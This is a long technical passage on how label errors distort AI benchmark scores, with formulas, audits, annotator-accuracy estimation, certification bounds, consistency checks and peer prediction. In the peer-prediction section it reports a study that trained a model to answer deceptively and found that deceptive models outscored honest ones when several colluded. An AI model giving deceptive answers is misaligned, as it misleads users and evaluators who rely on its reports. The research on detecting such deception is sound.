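Let *a* be the model's accuracy (the share of items on which it gives the true label) and let *h* be the share of items whose reference label is the true label. Suppose for now that the model is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabelled item than on any other. Its answer matches the reference label in two cases. Either both are right, which happens on a share *a·h* of the items, or both are wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), because a yes/no item has only one wrong answer to give. So

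score = *a·h* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

A perfect model scores only *h*, the share of labels that are correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it gets 90%, and a model that is right on 98% of items gets 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4%. This second model is marked wrong on 11.6% of the items. The label is wrong on 9.8% and the model is wrong on 1.8%, so label errors account for about 84% of its apparent mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar share, 82%, on SQuAD 2.0. In most of the fifteen older tests they checked, bad labels and bad questions explained more than half of the models' apparent failures.

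By the same formula, a more accurate model's lead in score over another model is its lead in accuracy times 2*h* − 1. As long as more than half of the labels are right, errors of this kind leave the better model ahead on average. But they shrink its lead, which makes the lead harder to tell from chance. Because the random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of items, detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/(2*h* − 1)² times as many items as error-free labels would.

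| Accuracy of the labels | Score of a perfect model | A two-point lead appears as | Items needed, compared with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.8 points | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 90% | 1.6 points | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 80% | 1.2 points | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 70% | 0.8 points | 6.3 times |

The last column assumes that both models answer the same items, so items on which they agree don't affect the comparison, whatever the label. If each model is scored on its own sample, as people and models often were in the human baselines, label errors add noise to both scores. Distinguishing 98% accuracy from 96% at the usual level of statistical significance then takes about 560 items per model with true labels, and about 3,300 per model with labels that are 90% accurate.

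*Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, for finding the better of two yes/no classifiers, it is best to spend extra money on labeling more items once each rather than on buying more votes per item. In the earlier example with independent errors, using five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 94.2%. Judging by the table, more items are probably the better purchase because five votes cost five times as much as one but make each item only about 2.2 times as informative.

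If *h* were known, anyone could undo the distortion using *a* = (score + *h* − 1)/(2*h* − 1). With *h* at 90%, a score of 88.4% gives back the 98%. But assuming that *h* is 92% would give 95.7%, and assuming that it is 89% would give 99.2%. Errors of this size hide the differences between leading models.

Estimating *h* to within a point is hard. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, attempted something similar for emotion labels on texts, with about three annotators per text. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated lowest error rate that any classifier could reach ranged from 26% to 39%. The estimated share of one classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share above 100% is impossible. The range would probably be narrower for PAWS because paraphrase is less subjective than emotion,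 but five judgments per pair isn't many either.

### Errors that the model repeats

The result changes if the model tends to be wrong on the mislabelled items. Suppose two models are scored on a test with *h* = 0.9. Model A, described above, is right on 98% of both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled items. Model B is right on 99% of the correctly labelled items but repeats 60% of the label errors.

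| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on correctly labelled items (90% of the test) | 98% | 99% |
| Right on mislabelled items (10% of the test) | 98% | 40% |
| True accuracy | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| Score | 88.4% | 95.1% |

Model B makes more than three times as many mistakes as Model A but scores 6.7 points higher against the flawed labels. A larger test with the same pattern of label errors would measure the gap more precisely but still rank Model B first.

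On a correctly labelled item, the score is accurate. On a mislabelled one, the model gains a point by being wrong and loses one by being right. So if *r* is the share of label errors that the model repeats,

score − accuracy = (1 − *h*)(2*r* − 1)

A model that repeats more than half of the label errors gets a score that is too high, and *r* can't be determined from the score alone. Even someone who knew that *h* was exactly 90% could only conclude from Model B's score of 95.1% that its accuracy is between 85.1% and 94.9%. They could at least tell that the model's errors were related to the labels' errors, because a model with unrelated errors can't score above *h*, except by luck on a small test.

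Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that labels with accuracy *h* are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the models' true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − *h*). With labels that are 90% accurate, the gap must exceed 20 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the correct order for a 2-point gap would require labels that are more than 99% accurate.

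Label errors can completely reverse the ranking of models. If every model in the comparison is right wherever the labels are right, the models differ only on mislabelled items. Each correct answer on those items loses the model a point, so the best model ranks last.

Experiments with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, suggest that the kind of label error matters more than the number of errors. Replacing the reference labels with the answers of Llama 3 70B, a model that is right on 79% of the questions, badly scrambled the ranking of the ten leading models of July 2024. Labels with random errors kept the ranking almost intact, even when only 60% of them were right.

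### What audits of test sets have found

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a model to flag the items with the least plausible labels, then showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it. About half of the flagged items failed this check. Error rates averaged 3.3% across the ten test sets and ranged from 1.1% to 3.9% across the three text datasets.

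These are lower bounds, and the true rates can be much higher. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the audit found that about 6% of the labels were wrong. Experts then looked at a sample of images that the model had not flagged, spending over a minute on each, and found a problem with 16% of them. In more than half of these cases, the photograph fitted two labels equally well. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true figure is closer to 20%.

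Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, since a model that agrees with a wrong label can't also agree with its correction. But that doesn't explain why the larger networks repeated more of the label errors. These networks had trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they have more in common with a fine-tuned BERT than with a general-purpose language model.

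Nahum and colleagues found ten wrong labels in their PAWS sample, or 6.2%, and after allowing for sampling error they estimate that at least 3.0% of labels in the whole dataset are wrong. In their samples from three other datasets, which cover summaries, dialogue and fact-checking, between 8.1% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong. The language models' confidence helped locate the errors. When the combined models were more than 95% confident in an answer that contradicted the label, the experts agreed with the models over two-thirds of the time.

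Their results also allow an estimate of *r* for real models. About 13% of the labels across the four samples were wrong. Based on how much the corrections changed each model's accuracy, the formula above implies that GPT-4 repeated about 12% of the label errors and the fine-tuned DeBERTa about 61%, which makes DeBERTa much like Model B. If DeBERTa's mistakes had been unrelated to the label errors, it would have repeated only 27% of those errors, the same as its overall error rate. The estimate for GPT-4 is probably somewhat too low because GPT-4 helped choose which labels to recheck.

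#### Three versions of the same labels

Recent evidence comes from a different task, word-sense disambiguation, in which a system picks the dictionary meaning of a word in a given sentence. The word "study", for example, can mean an investigation or the report that describes it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored each system's answers to 4,861 items separately against the original labels, a correction that other researchers published in 2022, and the paper's own further correction.

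| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | +9.7 |
| ConSeC (specialised) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | +3.1 |
| ESCHER (specialised) | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 | +3.7 |
| SANDWiCH (specialised) | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 | −1.4 |

The specialised systems had learned the task from labelled examples. One of them, SANDWiCH, ranks first under the original labels but scores about ten points below the general-purpose models under the corrected labels. This reversal occurs on a full test set, with no change in any system's answers.

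With the corrected labels, GPT-5.5's lead over ConSeC also grows from 3.6 points to 10.7, so the original labels understated it by two-thirds. Errors in a tenth of the labels would have reduced the lead by at most a fifth if they were unrelated to the systems' mistakes. The specialised systems must therefore have received credit for repeating label errors, perhaps because their training examples contained similar errors.

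In the 2026 correction, three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 items, chosen because at least six of eight variants of GPT-5.5 disputed the label. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, but they could not correct a wrong label that GPT-5.5 agreed with. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this favours language models, but they note that Claude Fable 5, which came out after they had chosen the items, gained 3.3 points from the review, while ConSeC and ESCHER gained less than one.

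That is only a partial safeguard, since models from different companies may share the same preferences. The 2022 column is stronger evidence, because a linguist made those corrections before any of the three general-purpose models existed, and these models still gained more than twice as much as the specialised systems did. The models could have seen the 2022 labels in training, but a model that only reproduced them would not have gained further from the 2026 changes.

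Some of the remaining mistakes may not be mistakes. All three lexicographers chose the same meaning for only 124 of the 363 items they reviewed. When Philippov and colleagues merged very similar dictionary meanings, the three leading models scored almost 99%.

### How much a few true labels can be stretched

Expert review of a whole test set is expensive, so a common shortcut is to pay experts for a few hundred labels and use a cheaper judge, such as a crowd or another language model, for the rest. Suppose the judge marks 90% of a model's 100,000 answers as correct. On a sample of 500 of those answers, experts accept 94% and the judge accepts 91%. The judge therefore underestimates the model's accuracy by about three points, and adding these to the original 90% gives a corrected estimate of 93%.

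This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average however biased the judge is. But the three-point correction comes entirely from the 500 expert labels, so the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the result is no more precise than it would be with 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels and no judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. No other unbiased method that uses the same data does better.

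The paper's main theorem covers a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so adding the judge's labels can at most double the effective number of expert labels. Five hundred expert labels, plus any number of the judge's, are worth no more than a thousand expert labels alone.

Suppose that a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong and that the judge also makes 20 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches every wrong answer and all its mistakes are false alarms. The 960 answers it accepts are then all correct, but half of the 40 it rejects are correct too.

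Without the judge, the variance of a single answer's correctness is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. With the judge, it is zero for accepted answers and 0.25 for rejected ones, which averages 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The judge removes just under half of the variance, so the expert sample is as informative as one 1.96 times its size would be without the judge. A judge that rejected more correct answers or accepted some wrong ones would remove less. The proof covers the remaining combinations and shows that the factor approaches two only when the model and the judge are equally accurate and both close to perfect.

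In most cases the gain is much smaller. For Model A, with annotators who are right 90% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, the factor is 1.14. Measuring the model's accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 750 expert labels alone, or 660 with unlimited annotator labels. For Model B, which repeats the annotators' errors, the gain is about 1%.

Dorner and colleagues found gains well below a factor of two in many of their tests on MMLU as well. With yes/no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The theorem holds for any model and any judge, including crowdworkers, as long as its assumptions hold.

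One assumption is that the experts' items are a random sample of the whole test. Sampling topic by topic could do better, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. This didn't help much in practice. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects.

The theorem also assumes that we know nothing about the judge except what we can learn from the data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes in its estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If these rates are known from another source, the limit of two need not apply. But they can change with the model under test. In Nahum and colleagues' data, the original labels accepted about 9% of GPT-4's wrong answers and about 30% of DeBERTa's, so rates measured on one of these models would give a wrong estimate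 for the other.

The most important assumption is that the judge is no better than the model. In the version of the theorem for judges that give probabilities, a judge with half as many errors as the model raises the limit from two to four, and one with a tenth as many raises it to twenty. A judge can be better than the model when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Checking is sometimes easier in reading comprehension, because the answer may point to the right sentence in a long passage. It is no easier for a yes/no paraphrase item, because checking whether "yes" is correct means answering the original question.

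## Estimating accuracy when no true labels exist

Correcting a score for label errors requires knowing how often the labels are right, which seems to require true labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate from medical records without knowing the true answer for any patient. The method compares the observers' answers with one another and assumes that observers make their mistakes independently.

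### The three-annotator identity

The idea is easiest to see with yes/no items. Code each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and multiply two annotators' votes on the same item. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Suppose that each annotator is equally likely to err whether the true label is yes or no, and that their errors are independent. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then over many items

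average product = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation. Votes and true labels are each +1 or −1, so the product of annotator 1's vote and the true label is +1 when the annotator is right and −1 when the annotator is wrong. If the annotator's accuracy is *a*₁, this product averages *a*₁ − (1 − *a*₁) = 2*a*₁ − 1. Likewise, annotator 2's product averages 2*a*₂ − 1. Multiplying the two products together leaves only the product of the two votes, because the true label appears twice and its square is 1. By independence, the average product of the votes is therefore (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

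Two annotators provide one equation with two unknowns. A third annotator brings the total to three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the average product is 0.48 for annotators 1 and 2, 0.32 for 1 and 3, and 0.24 for 2 and 3, meaning that the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. Then

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2*a*₁ − 1 is 0.8, and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so annotators 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

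The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Annotators with those accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often as annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Fu and colleagues rule out the lower set by assuming that the annotators do better than chance on average.

Dawid and Skene's full model allows more than two answers and lets annotators make some mistakes more often than others. Each annotator has a table, called a confusion matrix, with the probability of each response for each true answer. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes an algorithm that estimates these tables by alternating between two steps. The algorithm first uses its current estimates of the error rates to calculate the probability of each answer for each item, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It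 then re-estimates everyone's error rates as if those probabilities were correct. It repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving, although the result may be only a local optimum.

When errors really are independent, this is better than a majority vote, because the algorithm discovers who is careless and discounts their votes.

### Why shared errors look like competence

The annotators with trap items are right 80% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on one item in ten, which breaks the assumption of independence. Their average product is 0.47, so the identity puts their accuracy at about 84%.

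The sign problem explains most of the four-point error. Two annotators who are each right 30% of the time on a trap agree as often as two who are each right 70% of the time on an ordinary hard item. The identity therefore gives the same result for traps as for hard items on which people usually succeed. Replacing 30% with 70% on a tenth of the items raises the average accuracy from 80% to exactly 84%.

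The effect on the majority label is larger than four points. The table compares five annotators who have traps with five who match the identity's estimate, are 84.3% accurate on every item, and make independent errors.

| | No traps, 84.3% accurate | One item in ten a trap, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 42.6% of items | 43.0% of items |
| Four against one | 39.9% | 38.9% |
| Three against two | 17.5% | 18.2% |
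| Majority label is wrong | 3.0% | 10.5% |

The votes look almost the same in both cases, and even with several thousand items the difference could be mistaken for chance. But the majority label is wrong more than three times as often in the second case. An analyst who assumed independent errors there would conclude that 97% of the majority labels were right when only 89.5% were.

Fu and colleagues let the user specify which annotators' errors are related, and then apply the identity only to groups of three annotators whose errors are unrelated. This would help if two annotators were copying from each other, but not if the same items mislead every annotator, since no three annotators are then independent.

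#### How dependent real errors are

The best recent measurements come from language models acting as annotators. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 inference items from the MNLI dataset, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

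effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. By this formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and this answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, while independence would predict about 0.02%.

Dawid and Skene's method did not consistently beat a simple majority vote. It was right on 70.7% of the MNLI items, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. The two methods were almost level on SNLI, another inference dataset, and Dawid–Skene was 0.8 points ahead on a third.

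Some of the models' apparent errors may be the crowd's. If 100 people share a misreading that nine models avoid, Kohli's analysis counts nine correlated model errors. This probably isn't the main reason the effective number of votes was about two, because it was also about two on a different task whose correct answers did not come from a crowd vote.

Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these datasets. That is higher than the models' figure, but the same crowd's majority vote defines the correct answers, so any mistake that most people share is counted as correct. The estimate therefore leaves out the most damaging errors, and the real figure for people could well be lower.

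More accurate annotators don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which made them worth 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong models alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

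Using a single model's answers as the labels also biases accuracy estimates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each model used as a judge in this way overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers that don't.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, look for an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, which is easier than estimating either accuracy exactly. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

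#### A ceiling for the annotators

On an item with one true label, two annotators who are both right must agree. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two annotators with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ are then both right on at least *a*₁*a*₂ of the items, so they agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

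The strict version of this bound also pairs each annotator with themselves. These self-pairs always agree, which raises the bound. An approximate version without them is tighter, but it can fail when some annotators are much better than others.

The ceiling still holds when annotators share errors, because shared errors only make them agree more, which raises the ceiling. The annotators with traps agree on 74% of items, which gives a ceiling of about 86%, above their actual accuracy of 80%.

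#### A floor for the model

The floor on the model's accuracy is its ordinary benchmark score, the share of items on which it agrees with the aggregated human label, usually a majority vote. The model gains a point when it repeats a wrong label and loses one when it corrects it, so the score is a valid floor if, on mislabelled items, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the wrong label.

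#### The confidence score

Both bounds come from a finite number of items, so the gap between them could be luck. Xu and colleagues divide the gap into an allowance *t*ᵤ for error in the annotators' agreement and an allowance *t*ₗ for error in the model's score, chosen so that

√(ceiling² + *t*ᵤ) = floor − *t*ₗ

With *N* test items, the confidence score is then at least

1 − exp(−2*N t*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*N t*ₗ²)

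Each exponential is an upper bound on the probability that chance moved one measurement by more than its allowance. An algorithm searches for the division of the gap that gives the highest score. The score accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the two assumptions about annotators and models are false.

#### Tests with and without known answers

Xu and colleagues first tested the bounds on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten crowdworkers named the most common colour in 100 pictures and the most common shape in another 100. A computer had generated the pictures, so the true answers were known. The workers were right 84% of the time on colour and 54% on shape. Both bounds held, and the stronger of two models passed the test with more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape.

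The assumptions held too. In every case, the models were right on more than half of the pictures that the crowd's combined answer got wrong. The weaker model's rate on shapes was only 58%, though, and the percentages for shape are consistent with as few as 19 such pictures. This was also an easy test of the floor, because the workers had labelled only the test pictures. The models therefore could not have learned the workers' mistakes in training, whereas models trained on human labels can.

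The second test used SNLI and SST-2, a dataset of short texts that annotators rated as positive or negative. Neither dataset has a separate set of true answers.

| | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 | 1,821 |
| Annotators per item | 5 | 3 |
| Approximate human ceiling | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Strict human ceiling | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| Best model's floor | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Confidence, from the approximate ceiling | 0.9999 | 0.62 |

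The best models beat even the strict ceilings, but the published confidence scores use the approximate ones. Using the strict ceiling in the same formula lowers the confidence for SNLI from 0.9999 to roughly 0.7. For SST-2 it falls below zero, so the formula provides no assurance. The SST-2 result is weak with either ceiling.

Neither dataset tests reading comprehension or paraphrase, but MRPC's published agreement rate allows a rough calculation for paraphrase. Its two judges agreed on 84% of pairs, which gives an approximate ceiling of 92% and a strict one of 96%. BERT matched 85.4% of the MRPC labels, more than Nangia and Bowman's crowd did, but this method would not show that it is better than the average judge.

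#### When the floor gives way

On a yes/no task, the floor is higher than the true accuracy of any model that repeats more than half of the label errors. For Model B in the earlier reversal example, it would be two points too high.

A larger failure can cause the method to certify a model wrongly. Suppose every annotator is right on the same 70% of items, and each is right only 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 82%. They agree on 85.6% of items, so the approximate ceiling is 92.5%. With a large enough panel, the majority is wrong on nearly all of the hard items. A model that always gives the popular answer will then score close to 100%, with a true accuracy of about 70%. The method would certify it as better than the average annotator even though it is 12 percentage points worse.

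Fine-tuned models are the most likely to fail this way. The models that Xu and colleagues certified were trained on labels from the same datasets they were tested on. In Nahum and colleagues' data, the floor would have been false for the fine-tuned DeBERTa, which repeated about 61% of the label errors, and true for GPT-4, which repeated about 12%. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls models "super-consistent" when they agree with the human consensus more than people usually agree with each other, and says this pattern has two plausible interpretations.

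Xu and colleagues advise collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions. For the floor, only items with a wrong reference label are informative, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, 500 expert answers will yield only about 25 useful items. With so few, the estimated share of errors that the model repeats could easily be off by 20 percentage points. An estimate that rough is enough to distinguish GPT-4 from DeBERTa, but not to tell whether DeBERTa's share is above or below one half.

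### Consistency checks

Evaluators can also compare a model's answers with each other, without human labels. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers violate that relation, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

One of their checks asks a model the same question in different words, such as how likely it is that Cavendish bananas will make up less than half of world banana exports by 2035. Nobody knows the right probability yet, but it must be the same both times. On 104 such forecasting questions, each with three paraphrases, GPT-4's answers differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases, compared with 30.8% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Asking the identical question four times showed that randomness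 accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences.

The same reasoning applies to paraphrase tasks. If sentence A means the same as B, then B means the same as A, so a model's answer shouldn't depend on the order of the sentences. If the model labels A and B as paraphrases, and B and C as paraphrases, but not A and C, at least one of its three answers must be wrong.

For yes/no questions, these checks give an upper limit on accuracy. If a model contradicts itself on 6% of separate question pairs, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 3% of all its answers are wrong. The checks don't give a lower limit, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other. In the story of Susan's party, a reader who thinks the sick friend never recovered will wrongly but consistently say "no" when asked whether she recovered and "yes" when asked whether she was still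 ill.

Fluri and colleagues recognise that passing the checks proves little. Their best evidence that failures are still worth looking for comes from chess, where programs already play far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning. Yet on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the program Leela changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 on about 180 of 200,000 such boards when they were rotated or mirrored. Searching eight times as much made the program stronger and reduced its failures on the various chess checks by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but it still made errors that a beginner could recognise.

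Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to one fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

#### How many errors are consistent

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many mistakes consistency checks miss. They took 800 finance questions with known answers and altered them in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing, translating and reordering the options. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across variants. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

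By their counts, highly consistent answers were still wrong less often than the others (5.8% versus 34%). Discarding the others would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would have remained. Asking a second model would not have caught all of them. The two models shared consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the same question appears many times in the data under different alterations, so a few questions that are repeatedly answered wrong could account for many of the errors. The percentages also don't show how often consistent errors occur in reading comprehension. Older evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond finance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites research that found little or no correlation between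 accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This makes sense, since someone who holds a misconception will usually repeat it however the question is worded.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people by how well their answers predict other people's answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 as a way to reward honest reports that nobody can verify.

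One simple version gives an annotator a point for agreeing with a peer on the same question and subtracts a point for agreeing with that peer's answer to a different question. Someone who always answers "no" averages zero, because they match their peers equally often in both comparisons. If half of all votes are "yes" and annotators are right 80% of the time with independent errors, two annotators agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions. Each therefore scores 0.18 on average.

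The annotators with traps are equally accurate but score 0.24, because their shared mistakes also count as agreement. An annotator who answered every trap correctly would match a peer on only 30% of them, while one who always gave the popular wrong answer would match on 70%.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a special case of this problem, in which crowdworkers copy their answers from a language model. The usual scoring rewards copied answers because they agree closely. To prevent this, the researchers obtain a language model's answers themselves and compare two questions only if the model answered both the same way. Workers who merely copied that model then agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score about zero.

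In tests on two datasets of subjective judgments, this method worked well at detecting workers who copied some answers and answered others honestly. Detecting workers who combine their own judgment with the model's answers in more calculated ways may require many verified labels. The method also assumes that human answers are the ones worth having. When the model is more accurate than the annotators, the method gives no credit for agreement that the model's answers already explain, including agreement on correct answers.

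#### Applying it to language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The second model's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

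A helpful answer makes the other answers easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to lie. If their beliefs differ, a similar result holds approximately for large and varied groups.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers that scored well with an expert about one-sixtieth its size, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. The questions covered 85 subjects and included some reading comprehension.

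The scores are much less reliable as a measure of which answers are correct. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the highest correlation with correctness was 0.19, and the correlation was negative with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation.

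The method can also fail when too many participants give bad answers. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. The method resisted deception better with a much smaller expert.

Peer prediction is most promising against laziness and lying, where the annotator knows or could find out the right answer. An annotator who sincerely misreads the story about Susan's party is already answering honestly, and if most of the others misread it too, the score rewards the mistake.

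## Training a strong model on labels from weaker supervisors

Wrong labels can do less harm in training than in testing. A model trained on partly wrong labels can still learn the right rule, and may become more accurate than the people who labeled the data. Whether it does depends on how many labels are wrong and, often more importantly, on whether the model can predict which ones are wrong.

### Why a student can beat its labels

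Suppose a dataset of question pairs has one label per pair, 80% of the labels are right, and the errors are random. In 100 of the pairs, the questions differ only in the language they name, as in the Quora pair about learning Ukrainian and Turkish. About 80 of these pairs are labelled "not duplicate" and about 20 are labelled "duplicate". Nothing in the questions separates the 20 from the 80, so a model could fit all 100 labels only by memorising the exceptions individually. The much simpler rule that questions about different languages are not duplicates fits about 80 of them.

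A model that has learned this rule gives "not duplicate" a probability of about 80% on every such pair. Because it answers with the more probable option, it is right on all 100 pairs, although only 80 of its training labels were correct. Random errors follow no pattern, so the simplest rule that fits most of the data is often the true one.

Training therefore works rather like a majority vote, except that the votes come from similar items instead of several annotators. It can also fail in the same way. In the example with traps, one item in ten was a trap, and annotators usually got the traps wrong. If a model can recognise the traps as a group, it learns to give the annotators' usual wrong answer on all of them. It is then right on 90% of all items, which is more accurate than its labels but no better than a vote among an unlimited number of the same annotators.

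A shared human error does the most damage when the model can recognise the items that cause it. If nothing in the text distinguishes these traps from ordinary items, about 80% of the labels in any group of similar items are right, and the model can learn a rule that also holds for the traps.

### What patterned errors cost

Khan and Misri compared random label errors with patterned ones in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026). They used Laya, a small model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained it on 2,818 messages after changing some of the labels, then tested it on messages with unchanged labels.

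For random errors, they replaced a label with any other option. For patterned errors, they always used the wrong option that well-trained models most often confuse with the right one. For example, they labeled login questions as password questions. Laya scored 86.9% with unchanged labels.

| Share of labels changed | Change in accuracy, random errors | Change in accuracy, patterned errors |
|---|---|---|
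| 10% | −0.2 points | – |
| 20% | −3.4 points | −7.4 points |
| 40% | −8.7 points | – |

A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, so Khan and Misri estimated how much a 3.5% error rate in the training labels would lower performance. The estimated drop was about 0.1 points for random errors and 1.3 points for errors between easily confused options.

The thirteenfold difference is much less reliable than it looks. Both estimates assume a straight line between the clean model and the nearest noisy run, which had 10% errors in the random case and 20% in the patterned one. Using the 20% runs for both gives 0.6 points for random errors and 1.3 for patterned ones. Khan and Misri also ran each noisy condition only once, and their interval for the random case runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.5. At a 20% error rate, the measured loss from patterned errors was about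 twice the loss from random ones.

More data made random errors less harmful. At an error rate of 20%, they lowered the score by 5.6 points when Laya trained on half of the messages and by 3.4 points when it trained on all of them. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random errors was as useful as about 1,100 correctly labelled messages, but with 20% patterned errors it was as useful as only about 455.

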